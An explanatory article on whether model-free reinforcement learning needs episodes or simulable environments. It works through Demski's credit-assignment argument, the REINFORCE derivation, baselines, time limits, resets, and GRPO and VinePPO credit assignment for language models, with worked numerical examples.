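# Whether model-free reinforcement learning requires episodes or simulable environments

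## What are model-free learning, episodes and simulators, and what is the dispute?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, improves its behaviour by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Nobody shows it the right action, but over time it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Some methods build a predictor of how actions affect the world and use it to choose between them. Model-free methods learn directly which actions bring more reward, without a predictor. Agents trained this way have learned to play board games and video games and to control robots, mostly in tasks that researchers had divided into separate attempts, called episodes, and mostly in computer simulations. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, argues in the essay *The Credit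 Assignment Problem* (2019) that episodes and simulations do much of what a predictor would otherwise have to do. Demski concludes that model-free learning is a poor description of an agent in the open world, where nothing restarts.

### The learner and its reward

At each time step, a household robot that tidies rooms is in some state, which includes its position, its battery charge and the location of every toy and cup. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose its next action. It receives a reward of 1 each time it puts an object in its proper place, and 0 otherwise. The return from a given moment is the sum of the rewards that follow.

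Designers often make later rewards count for less by picking a discount factor γ, a number below one, and defining the return as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₖ is the reward that arrives k steps from now. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. That difference is enough to make the robot prefer the shorter route to the toy box. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the robot would have no reason to cross an empty room to fetch a toy.

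A value function is a learned estimate of the expected return from a state, or from an action in a state. A robot holding a dirty cup by the dishwasher has received no reward yet, but its state has a high value because a reward usually follows.

The dispute centres on credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions deserve credit or blame for a reward. Suppose the robot pushes the playroom door shut at step 12 and so cannot reach the toy box at step 32. It took many other actions in between, and most of them had nothing to do with the failure. Demski defines credit assignment more broadly, as the problem of turning feedback into improvements in a strategy, and counts elections, wages and criminal law as examples.

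In reinforcement learning, a model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and reward. A model-based robot uses a model, either learned or supplied by its designers, to choose or improve its actions. Before releasing a cup, for example, it can predict that the cup will fall. A model-free robot learns a policy or a value function directly from experience. It may learn to carry cups carefully without ever being trained to predict that a released cup will fall. Young (2024) likewise distinguishes methods that learn a world model from methods that learn a value function directly, and argues that the former make better use of prior knowledge about how the world is structured. A value function does predict return, but a method that learns only a value function is still conventionally called model-free because it doesn't predict states or observations.

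The label "model-free" thus describes the learner, not the conditions under which it trains. The same learning rule can run on a robot in a real flat or on a simulated robot in a simulated flat. In the simulated case, a detailed model of the environment runs on the same computer, but the learner receives only the states and rewards that the model produces.

### What the word "episode" bundles together

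White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent reaches a terminal state and something then "teleports" it back to a start state. For the tidying robot, an episode might be one evening in which the toys lie scattered at eight and the robot docks at ten, after which its owner scatters the toys again for the next attempt. This arrangement combines a termination, a reset and a series of fresh starts, each of which can occur without the other two.

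Termination is the point after which the learner stops counting rewards towards the return for earlier actions. White showed that a designer can impose it without changing the environment. Her example is a chain of three states where every step has a reward of −1 and moving right from the third state leads back to the first. The textbook treatment adds a fictitious state after the third, where the agent stays forever and receives zero reward. White instead keeps the loop and sets the discount factor to zero on that one transition. This multiplies all later rewards by zero, so an agent that always moves right has a return of −3 from the first state under either treatment, even though it never stops moving in the loop.

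Where the sum of rewards ends affects which behaviour looks best. In a second example from White, a taxi in a small grid city picks up a passenger and delivers her. Nearly every step gives a reward of −1, and turns add a small penalty that doubles when the passenger is aboard. With a discount of zero at the pickup, the best policy saved on turns before reaching the passenger but left the taxi badly placed for the rest of the trip, for a total reward of −8. With a discount of 0.1 at the pickup, later penalties counted a little, so the taxi approached from a better side and earned −7.7. The gap is small, but the two setups differed only in the discount at the pickup.

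A reset returns the environment to a starting state by means other than the agent's ordinary actions, as when the owner carries the robot to its dock. Resets can happen without termination. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) built versions of standard robot-control tasks in which a simulated robot that falls returns to a starting pose and receives a penalty of 10, but rewards after the fall still count for the actions before it. A fast gait may then earn more reward overall even if the robot occasionally falls. If rewards stopped counting at a fall, the robot would lose everything it might have earned afterwards, so it would learn to put staying upright ahead of almost everything else.

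Fresh starts from the same distribution give the learner comparable trials. The owner need not scatter the toys identically each night, as long as the chances of each arrangement stay the same. An average over a hundred evenings then estimates how good a policy is. Moving the robot once into a new flat is also a reset, but a single reset doesn't provide repeated trials to average over. *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the start distribution an explicit part of the problem, because performance per episode is undefined without it, and analyses the succession of episodes as one long process with a stable long-run average.

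### What a simulator offers

A simulator is a copy of the environment that researchers can run at will. It can run faster than real time, so a simulated evening of tidying may take seconds. Researchers can run many copies at once, so a thousand simulated robots can tidy a thousand flats and pool what they learn. They can also restart the simulator from a chosen state. For example, they can place the robot over the carpet with a full cup in its gripper, try one action, restore the exact starting state, and try another. They couldn't do this in a real flat, because a spill would stain the carpet.

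Simulators and episodes usually come together, but either can exist without the other. The owner who scatters toys every evening gives a real robot episodes without a simulator. In part of their study, Wan and colleagues used a simulator without episodes, running learners for three million steps at a time and never resetting them.

### Experience in one unbroken stream

In a continuing task, the interaction never terminates and all rewards count. A robot that tidies one household for years faces such a task. Wan and colleagues give other examples, including inventory management, content recommendation and investment portfolio management, where the market cannot be reset to its initial state.

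In continuing tasks, the plain sum of rewards can't measure success. A robot that earns 1 at every step and a robot that earns 1 at every other step both collect an infinite total, so the sum cannot rank them. One remedy is to discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals become 100 and about 50. Another is to use the average reward per step over the long run, which is 1 for the first robot and ½ for the second. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) recommends average reward as the well-defined objective for continuing tasks when the learner has to approximate, as a neural network does. *Towards Reinforcement Learning in the Continuing Setting* (2021) surveys both remedies and argues that solution methods for continuing tasks, unlike those for episodic tasks, are not well understood, either theoretically or experimentally.

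Whether anything can learn well in such a stream depends on the environment, and four terms describe what matters.

- An environment is ergodic if the effects of the starting state fade and every relevant state keeps coming back: whether the robot began the year in the kitchen or the hall makes no difference to where one would expect to find it in June.
- The mixing time is roughly how many steps that fading takes, perhaps an hour's worth for the robot's position and months for a badly packed cupboard.
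- An environment is weakly communicating if, apart from passing states such as the robot's first minutes in its delivery box, the robot can get from any state to any other by some course of action.
- A trap is a state, or set of states, with poor reward from which no action leads back, such as the foot of the cellar stairs for a robot on wheels.

Whether a situation is a trap can depend on what help is available. Wan and colleagues mention a cleaning robot that gets caught in cables and might signal for somebody to put it back on its dock. If that signal is not among its actions, the robot may stay stuck permanently.

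### Demski's thesis

Demski starts with an example of learning with a model. Managers who understand how their company fits together can usually tell whether profits fell because of weak sales or high production costs, so they know roughly which department to change. He argues that model-free learning, which does without such understanding, in practice relies on assumptions hidden by its name, even though it seems to need fewer of them. One part of his argument is about simulators and the other is about episodes.

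Given a simulable environment, one can estimate how good a policy is by running it many times, and then move the policy towards whatever scored better. Although the learning rule makes no predictions, Demski calls this "100% cheating", because it works only where somebody already has a good model of the environment. A simulator is a model in the ordinary technical sense, since it takes a state and an action and returns a possible next state, but the researcher has this model rather than the learner. Demski made a related point in the comments on *The Credit Assignment Problem*, after a reader proposed crediting each contributor to a group decision by rerunning the decision without that contributor. Demski replied that a learner acting in the world cannot rerun anything unless it has a model.

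Demski's argument about episodes concerns their termination. He defines an episode as a stretch of time whose rewards we assume to be self-contained, such as one game of chess or one play of an Atari video game. The learner can credit every move in the game with the result, so it doesn't need to match particular rewards to particular moves. Demski objects that this coarse matching depends on a strong assumption about which rewards belong to which actions. Suppose the tidying robot crams everything into the hall cupboard on Monday and earns full reward, but on Tuesday the cupboard will not open. If each day is a separate episode, the robot never counts Tuesday's loss against Monday's decision. Demski adds that an animal cannot divide its experience into unrelated stretches, and he says much the same of evolution and markets. He concludes that learning of this kind "won't do as a model of intelligent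 agency in the wild".

Demski grants that, in practice, simulators allow far more trials than reality could and most tasks reduce reasonably well to episodes. He is interested in whether a general account of intelligent action could leave out learned predictions.

The word "model" means different things in the two parts. A simulator generates the consequences of actions, while an episode boundary contains no information about them. For example, the rule that rewards after ten o'clock do not count doesn't specify what happens to a dropped cup. Demski puts "model" in quotation marks when he applies it to episodes, and explains that he means a strong assumption. One can accept his point about episodes, which White's taxi example supports on a small scale, without calling the assumption a model.

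Demski also gives a more careful version, in which a learner needs either a learned model that matches rewards to actions or some assumption that lets it match them. Episodes are one such assumption and ergodicity is another. This is weaker than the claim that model-free learning requires episodes or a simulator, because it allows for an ergodic environment, which returns the agent to the same situations without being reset. Demski held all this tentatively. He called the essay "slightly crazy" at the top and revised it after commenters told him that some model-free methods need no episodes. In an exchange with the AI researcher Rohin Shah, he accepted one such method as a "plausible counterexample", though he suspected that it still relied on ergodicity.

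### Three senses of "requires"

Much of the disagreement is about what "requires" means. It could mean that no model-free agent could, even in principle, improve at all without episodes or a simulator. One agent that improves from unbroken experience in the real world, however slowly, would refute that claim.

Model-free learning might instead require episodes or simulators for a guarantee, because without them nobody could prove that the learner will end up with a good policy. Settling this question takes a proof or a counterexample, and one robot's success in one flat is not enough. Wan and colleagues state that no algorithm can guarantee the quality of what it learns unless the environment is weakly communicating, because otherwise the agent may enter poor states that it can never leave. Their example is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that cannot stand up again once it has fallen.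 This limit applies to model-based learners too, since a robot that must learn about stairs from experience may learn only by falling down them.

Learning might instead require episodes or simulators in practice, because existing algorithms and machines are too slow or too unreliable without them. Only experiments can show this, and a better algorithm can overturn the conclusion. Wan and colleagues found that several standard algorithms did significantly worse in tasks without resets than in tasks with them. They had chosen the tasks without resets to be weakly communicating, so the robots could always have recovered, and traps cannot explain the result. However, the experiments all ran in simulation, so they provide evidence about resets but little evidence about what a learner loses when it must train at real-world speed.

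Demski's remarks move between these senses. His statement that one "can only learn" thanks to a good model is a claim about principle. His comment on mixing times is about the gap between a guarantee and practice. He allows that real life may well be ergodic, but says it mixes so slowly that the universe would reach its heat death before the learner's estimates settled. A proof of eventual convergence could then be correct but useless to any agent.

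## How does an episode let an agent learn without predicting consequences?

The simplest model-free way to improve a policy is to wait for an episode to end, add up the rewards, and make every action in the episode more likely in proportion to the total. Williams named this rule REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992) and suggested calling it "non-model-based". The rule contains no predictor and does not identify which action led to which reward, but on average it still moves the policy toward higher expected reward.

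### Why the environment's probabilities drop out

Let θ stand for the parameters of the tidying robot's policy, which are the adjustable numbers in its neural network. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and p(s′|s, a) for the probability that the environment then moves to state s′. One evening of tidying produces a trajectory τ, the record of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on to the last step. Its probability is a product in which the environment and the policy take turns:

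P(τ) = p(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × p(s₁|s₀, a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁, a₁) × …

The robot's network computes the π factors. The p factors depend on the flat, including how slippery its floors are and what happens to a dropped cup.

If R(τ) is the total reward in a trajectory, the expected reward is J = Σ P(τ)R(τ), summed over all possible trajectories. The robot needs the policy gradient ∇J, the direction in which to change θ so that J rises. Changing θ alters how likely each trajectory is but not the reward it contains, so ∇J = Σ R(τ)∇P(τ). The robot cannot compute this sum because it doesn't know the p factors. However, the gradient of a logarithm is ∇log P = ∇P/P, which means that ∇P(τ) equals P(τ)∇log P(τ). Substituting this gives

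∇J = Σ P(τ) × R(τ) × ∇log P(τ).

The right-hand side is now an average over trajectories, weighted by how often each occurs. The robot can therefore estimate it by running some episodes, computing R(τ)∇log P(τ) for each, and taking the mean. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2001) traces this technique, the likelihood-ratio method, to work from the 1960s.

The logarithm also turns the product into a sum, with one term for each factor. The terms log p(s₀) and log p(s′|s, a) do not contain θ, since the robot's parameters affect whether it drops a cup but not what a dropped cup does. Their gradients are zero, and only the policy's terms remain:

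∇log P(τ) = ∇log π(a₀|s₀) + ∇log π(a₁|s₁) + …

The robot can compute each of these terms from its own network. The environment's probabilities still matter, because they determine how often each trajectory occurs. If carrying two cups at once usually ends in a breakage, that action will usually appear in episodes with low reward. The robot doesn't have to predict the breakage, because breakages happen in the flat at their actual rate and the average over episodes includes their effect.

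The update becomes less noisy if each action gets credit only for the rewards that follow it, up to the end of the episode. As it stands, the rule multiplies the term for the action at step 12 by the whole episode's reward, including a reward at step 5 that the action cannot have caused. That earlier reward is already a fixed number when the robot reaches step 12. The average of ∇log π(a|s) over the policy's own choices is Σ π(a|s)∇log π(a|s) = Σ ∇π(a|s), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Multiplying by a fixed number leaves that average at zero, so the robot can drop the earlier reward without changing the expected update. Demski points out that this assumes later actions never cause earlier rewards, and does not object to that assumption.

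A program can apply the refined rule with a running total, known as an eligibility trace. After each action, it adds ∇log π(a|s) to the trace. Whenever a reward arrives, it multiplies the reward by the trace to get a change to the parameters. It resets the trace to zero when the episode ends. In Baxter and Bartlett's version for experience that isn't divided into episodes, the trace decays gradually instead.

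### An episode with one relevant choice

Suppose the robot makes two yes/no choices each evening, first whether to open the playroom door and then whether to switch on its lamp. At the end, it receives a reward of 1 if it opened the door, regardless of what it did with the lamp. Each choice has its own parameter θ, which the logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) converts into a probability of yes. Both parameters start at 0, so both probabilities start at ½. Williams shows that the gradient of log π for such a choice is 1 − p after a yes and −p after a no, which is +0.5 or −0.5 here. The robot multiplies each gradient by the reward, or by the reward minus a constant called a baseline.

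| Door | Lamp | Reward | Door update | Lamp update | Door update, baseline 0.5 | Lamp update, baseline 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| yes | no | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| no | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The four episodes are equally likely. Without a baseline, the door's parameter moves by 0.25 on average. This is the true gradient, because the expected reward equals the probability p of opening the door, and the slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p) = 0.25. The lamp's parameter moves up or down by 0.5 in every rewarded episode, although the lamp doesn't affect the reward. These movements average zero because the lamp is on in half of the rewarded episodes and off in the other half. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski compares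 the process to giving a chief executive a fraction of each quarter's profit without knowing whether the executive deserved it. Some bad decisions earn a bonus, but the undeserved bonuses cancel out over many quarters.

Subtracting a baseline leaves both averages unchanged, for the same reason that earlier rewards could be dropped. If something averages zero, multiplying it by a number that doesn't depend on the action gives a product that also averages zero. But the baseline makes the updates vary less. A baseline of 0.5 halves the variance of the lamp update, from 0.125 to 0.0625. The door update becomes 0.25 in every episode, because a failure with the door shut now makes the agent more likely to open it.

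Baselines matter more when all rewards are large and positive. If the evening pays 11 with the door open and 10 with it shut, the rule without a baseline moves the door's parameter by +5.5 or −5. The average is still 0.25, but a few evenings with the door shut could make opening it so unlikely that the robot rarely tries it again. Williams notes that without a baseline such a learner has some chance of settling permanently on the worse choice, while any baseline between the two payoffs always moves it towards the better one. The theorem covers the average direction of an update. Williams did not prove that the rule converges in general, and a learner that follows it can still end up at a policy that is only locally best.

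### Noise in longer episodes

Suppose the robot makes 100 choices like the one about the lamp. Each has its own parameter and, with the baseline, adds 0.0625 to the variance of the update, for a total of 6.25. The typical size of the noise in a single episode is the square root of that, 2.5, which is ten times the useful movement of 0.25 in the door's parameter. Averaging over episodes divides the variance by their number, so reducing the noise to a tenth of the useful movement takes 100 episodes with one irrelevant choice and 10,000 with a hundred.

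Williams found the episodic rule "especially slow" in simulations and attributed this to the way it spreads credit evenly over all past steps. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) argue more generally that when no single action has much influence on the return, the variance of the gradient estimate grows nearly in proportion to the length of the episode, because the sum of the ∇log π terms has one roughly uncorrelated term for each step. They add that discounting, or a value function, shortens the effective length and has been critical to success on Atari games. However, both can bias the estimate. For example, if discounting makes later rewards negligible, the estimate leaves out the long-term effects of actions.

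Dropping the rewards that precede an action helps when rewards arrive throughout the episode. *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019) cites proofs that the variance of the plain rule grows polynomially with episode length, while the variance of the refined rule doesn't depend on length. This result must need some further condition, such as a discount that shrinks late rewards, because the two rules are identical in the door example, where the only reward comes at the end and there are no earlier rewards to drop.

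Salimans and colleagues kept the variance from growing with episode length by matching rewards even more coarsely. Their method adds random noise to the policy's parameters before an episode, keeps the altered parameters fixed until it ends, and then moves the policy towards the alterations that scored well. Because it scores whole sets of parameters rather than individual actions, the variance does not depend on the number of steps. The method matched the final performance of a standard policy-gradient method on most Atari games, but used 3 to 10 times as much data.

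Coarse credit is common despite the noise. Developers often train language models to solve maths problems by sampling several answers to one question and checking which are correct. They then give every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer the same score, based on how that answer compared with the others. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how one such update changed each token's probability. Nearly half the tokens became less likely despite a positive score or more likely despite a negative one. The share of tokens that became more likely was similar in correct and incorrect answers.

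Their explanation resembles the lamp example, but it operates within a single update. Correct and incorrect answers share many tokens, such as formatting and stock phrases, and changing the network for one occurrence of a token also affects other occurrences. Correct answers raise the probability of shared tokens and incorrect answers lower it, so these changes tend to cancel, and what remains favours the tokens more typical of correct answers. To test whether tokens affect one another like this, Cheng and colleagues removed selected tokens from an update. Removing other uncertain occurrences of the same token lowered that token's probability in about 75% of cases, compared with about 50% when they removed tokens at random. They also sampled many continuations from individual tokens to estimate how often each led to a correct answer. Tokens that training had made more likely led to correct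 answers more often than those it had made less likely, whether they came from correct or incorrect answers. This is still a hypothesis about these networks, but it suggests that scoring only the whole answer can produce useful credit for individual steps.

### What the episode has to supply

The derivation never matched individual rewards to individual actions, but it relied on three properties of episodes. First, the rewards had to end, because the robot cannot calculate R(τ) while they are still arriving. Second, the trajectories had to come from comparable starts. Williams assumes that the environment's random behaviour stays the same over time and that trials are independent, since otherwise the expected reward for a given θ would depend on when a trial ran and what happened before it. Third, R(τ) had to include every relevant reward that the actions affect, so actions in one episode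 could not affect rewards in another.

*Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* formally defines episodic learning by two conditions. First, after an episode ends, the probabilities of what comes next must be the same regardless of how it ended or what action the agent took at that point. This makes the starts of episodes comparable and prevents one episode from affecting the next. Second, the average length of an episode must be finite under every policy. Balancing a pole without a time limit fails the second condition, because a good enough policy may balance the pole forever. A language model's answer to a maths question fits the definition unusually well, because the answer ends, the developer can ask the question again, and one answer doesn't affect the conditions for the next.

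A household robot's actions in one episode may affect the next. Suppose the robot tidies one room each evening, and each evening is an episode. Careful work earns a reward of 8. Sweeping everything into the corridor is faster and earns 10, but it blocks the door to the next evening's room, which reduces the robot's reward there by 5. Always sweeping therefore earns 5 per evening, compared with 8 for always working carefully. Yet within any single evening, sweeping earns 2 more than careful work, whether or not the door was blocked at the start.

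Suppose the robot sweeps with probability ½, again controlled by a logistic parameter. REINFORCE changes that parameter by 0.25 × 2 = +0.5 on average, which makes sweeping more likely. But the true gradient of long-run reward per evening is 0.25 × (2 − 5) = −0.75, so the robot should sweep less. Averaging over more evenings would remove the noise in the lamp example, but here it only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. The robot could correct the error by also counting the next evening's reward towards tonight's choice, though this would add that evening's noise to the estimate. If the blockage lasted a month, the robot would have to count a month of rewards.

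### Time limits that are not endings

Researchers often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, even when the task has no natural end. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two cases that need opposite treatment.

In the first case, the time limit is part of the task, and the agent has to know how much time is left. The simplest example from Pardo and colleagues has two states. In the first, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to the second for a reward of 1. It can never leave the second state, where every further step gives a reward of −1. The best plan is to jump on the last step, but an agent that cannot observe the remaining time cannot learn this, because every step before the jump looks the same to it. REINFORCE fails here too, although it uses complete returns. When Pardo and colleagues gave the remaining time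 to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it learned to dive forward just before the time limit, which gained it some extra distance but would have made it fall if the episode had continued.

In the second case, the time limit exists only so that the researcher can restart the robot often and from varied positions. The cutoff resets the robot without terminating the task, and treating it as a termination distorts the agent's value estimates. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 at every step and could go on indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.99, its current pose is worth about 100. If the time limit ends the episode one step later and the learner counts all future reward as zero, the target value for the same pose is 1. The learned value ends up somewhere between these two targets, depending on how often the time limit interrupts the robot.

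The remedy is to add the estimated value of the state where the time limit ended the episode, so that the target becomes 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, as it would be anywhere else in the episode. Using a value estimate in place of rewards not yet received is called bootstrapping. With this correction, a Hopper trained only on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. Plain REINFORCE has no value function to estimate the missing rewards, so rewards after the cutoff don't affect what it learns.

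### In what sense the episode is a model

Demski describes the episode as a kind of model, simple and hardwired, and "hardwired" is accurate for REINFORCE. In a table with a row for every action the robot ever takes and a column for every reward it ever receives, REINFORCE puts a 1 where the reward comes later in the same episode as the action, and a 0 everywhere else. The designer fixes this table in advance, and no experience changes it.

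A misplaced 1 credits the lamp for a reward that came from the door, which adds noise but leaves the average correct, whereas a misplaced 0 ignores the harm from a blocked door and makes the average wrong. The strong assumption that Demski objects to is therefore the one behind the zeros, that no action contributed to rewards outside its episode. The learner doesn't assume that every action in an episode contributed to that episode's reward.

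Even so, the table predicts no consequences. A robot with a learned model could predict the state of tomorrow's door, find the prediction wrong, and correct the model. REINFORCE cannot discover a misplaced zero, because it never compares tonight's choice with tomorrow's reward.

The zeros can also reflect a preference. If the designer of a chess program cares only about winning the current game, ignoring later games is part of the goal rather than a claim that could be true or false. But the robot's owner wants the flat tidy every evening, so the robot's zeros imply that tonight's work has no effect on tomorrow's. This is false because of the blocked door.

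## What does a simulator add?

An episode boundary determines which rewards count for which actions, while a simulator supplies the experience itself. A simulator can also run fast, run in parallel copies, restart, and allow repeated attempts from the same state. In *Position*, Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) attribute the copies and restarts to the lack of real consequences in a simulator, where a broken cup doesn't have to be replaced. Model-free methods vary widely in how much they depend on these benefits. REINFORCE needs none of them, while some recent methods for training language models could not work without restarts.

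### Speed and parallel copies

Some physical systems allow a controller to act only once every five minutes. At that pace, two million steps, a modest training run in simulation, would take 19 years. Vandergrift and colleagues point out that the pauses leave plenty of time for computation, so the learner could reuse its old experience many times, but that gives it no new experience.

Parallel copies shorten the wait further. In the earlier example with a hundred irrelevant choices, the robot needed 10,000 evenings to average out the noise. A thousand simulated flats running at once can produce that many evenings in the time one flat takes to simulate ten. The resulting estimate is no better than one from 10,000 successive evenings under the same policy. PQN, a method that learns a value function, can use up to 1,024 copies of an environment. To test how much it depends on them, Vandergrift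 and colleagues ran it on a simplified Atari game with 128 copies and then with one. With one copy it learned much more slowly. It also performed worse after the same number of updates, because each update used less data. The remedy was to let the single copy run longer before each update, which gives up the speed that made the method attractive.

### Restarts from a chosen state

Suppose a robot must make ten correct decisions in a row to reach a reward, and before training it gets each one right half the time. If any mistake ends the attempt, the robot reaches the reward about once in 1,024 attempts. If it can restart from the furthest point it has reached, it needs about two attempts for each decision, or 20 in all.

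Go-Explore, a method from 2021, used restarts like these on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires systematic exploration. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) reports that Go-Explore beat the best agents trained without restarts by a wide margin, and that nobody had since closed the gap.

To restart a task, the researcher has to save everything that affects what happens next, which is possible in a simulator but not in a real kitchen. For an Atari game, *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) saves the emulator's internal state and the recent frames the agent has seen. For a simulated robot hand, it saves the positions and velocities of the joints, the random seed that placed the objects, and details such as whether the hand has already touched its target.

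Even crude restarts can help. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Vandergrift and colleagues trained a car with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, and placed it in a random state every 500 steps. After two million steps they switched to ordinary starts, and the policy quickly overtook one trained without random restarts. The early restarts had put the car on parts of the hill that it would rarely have reached on its own.

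Returning the agent to its usual starting state at random times can also speed up learning, and doesn't require a simulator. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) gives two reasons. Resets can help the agent reach rewards more often by cutting off long, fruitless wandering, and they can change how information about those rewards spreads to the value estimates of other states. However, a reset wastes time if the agent was already close to its goal.

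### Several attempts from the same state

According to Demski, one obstacle to learning how to act is that an agent gets feedback only for the action it chose, not for the alternatives. A simulator removes this obstacle.

Suppose the robot picks up a full cup, and carrying it carefully earns 1 more reward than carrying it fast. The rest of the evening may add anything from 5 to 25, depending on the state of the flat at that moment. If the robot is careful on Monday and fast on Tuesday, the difference between the two returns mostly reflects how the flat differed between the two evenings. In a simulator, a researcher can save Monday's state, let the robot finish the evening carefully, then restore the state and let it finish fast, so that both returns start from the same flat. Luck later in the evening still adds noise, which repeated attempts average out.

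The "vine" variant of Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2015, runs several new continuations from states along a trajectory to estimate how good each state is. This works only where one can restart from the middle of an episode. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) notes that such environments are rare in ordinary reinforcement learning. Gym, the standard software interface for reinforcement-learning tasks, allows resets only to the initial state. The method has since become practical with language models, because generation can easily restart from a partial text.

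### A group of answers to one prompt

The simplest use of repeated attempts restarts only from the beginning. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this for the whole-answer scoring described earlier, in which every token in an answer gets the same score. It samples a group of G answers to one prompt, gives each a reward R, and subtracts the group's mean:

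Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_G)/G.

The result, called the advantage, takes the place of the reward in a REINFORCE update.

Suppose a language model writes six answers to a maths problem, and a program finds two of them correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.33. Subtracting the mean gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.67 and each incorrect one −0.33. GRPO also divides these by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.47, so the advantages become +1.41 and −0.71.

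The group mean is an irregular baseline because it includes the answer's own reward, so it isn't independent of the answer. A related method, RLOO, subtracts the mean reward of the other answers instead, which gives 1 − 0.2 = +0.8 for a correct answer and 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 for an incorrect one. Before the rescaling, GRPO's advantages are exactly five-sixths of these, so including the answer's own reward shortens the step without changing its direction.

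GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong, because every advantage is then zero. If the language model solves a problem one time in a hundred, about 94% of groups of six contain no correct answer. GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same credit. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) judges this tolerable for a single chain of reasoning but much worse for tasks with dozens of turns.

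### Restarts in the middle of an answer

VinePPO applies the vine idea to such a chain. It splits an answer into reasoning steps, returns to the text as it stood before each step, and has the language model write K new continuations from there. The share of continuations that reach the correct answer estimates the value of that point. Every token in a step receives the same credit, which is the value after the step minus the value before it. VinePPO uses the extra continuations only to estimate values and trains the policy on the original answers.

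The table compares the two methods on one correct and one incorrect answer. It assumes nine continuations from each point and a GRPO group in which a third of the answers were correct, and it leaves out the rescaling.

| Answer | Step | Value before | Value after | VinePPO credit | GRPO credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Restates the problem | 3/9 | 3/9 | 0 | +0.67 |
| Correct | Finds the right substitution | 3/9 | 9/9 | +0.67 | +0.67 |
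| Correct | Works out the result | 9/9 | 1 (final reward) | 0 | +0.67 |
| Incorrect | Sets up a useful equation | 3/9 | 6/9 | +0.33 | −0.33 |
| Incorrect | Makes a sign error | 6/9 | 0/9 | −0.67 | −0.33 |
| Incorrect | Works out the result | 0/9 | 0 (final reward) | 0 | −0.33 |

The VinePPO credits in each answer add up to the final reward minus the value at the start. GRPO gives that full amount to every step, while VinePPO divides it among the steps according to how the chance of success changed at each one. VinePPO can therefore reward a good step in a failed answer, which GRPO would discourage until other answers cancelled the mistake.

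Kazemnejad and colleagues tested VinePPO on two language models, with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and two sets of maths problems, one grade-school and one competition level. They compared it with ordinary PPO, which learns a critic to estimate the same values, and with GRPO, RLOO and other methods. Each method trained on 64 answers per question. VinePPO and PPO differed only in the source of their value estimates. VinePPO reached the highest test accuracy in every case.

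Comparing the methods at an equal number of answers favors VinePPO, because that count excludes the extra continuations, roughly 90 for a ten-step answer. Running time is a fairer comparison. On the competition problems, an update took up to five times as long as in PPO with the small model and twice as long with the large one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the small model and two-thirds with the large one, because it needed far fewer updates. Raising K from 1 to 3 and then to 9 improved accuracy each time.

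To find out what was wrong with the critic, Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the true value of many intermediate points from 256 continuations each. They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic ranked the best one highest. For most of training, it did hardly better than chance. Its errors also grew towards the end of an answer, where the text differs most from its training data, while the errors of the restart estimates shrank.

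These results show that restarts can beat one well-tuned critic on maths problems, but not whether a better critic could do as well. *TPPO* (2026) improves how the critic learns without generating extra continuations.

### Text, tools and websites

VinePPO can restart easily because the state of a text task is just the prompt and the tokens so far, and each action only appends a token. To return to an earlier state, one feeds the partial text back into the language model. However, Zhang notes that this may not restore the exact cached computations and random-number state of the original run, and recommends repeating identical branches to measure the difference.

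When a language model runs commands, edits files or uses websites, the transcript no longer contains the whole state. A command may have deleted a file that doesn't appear in the transcript, and a web page may have changed since the last visit. Feeding the transcript back to the model then puts it in a different situation from the original.

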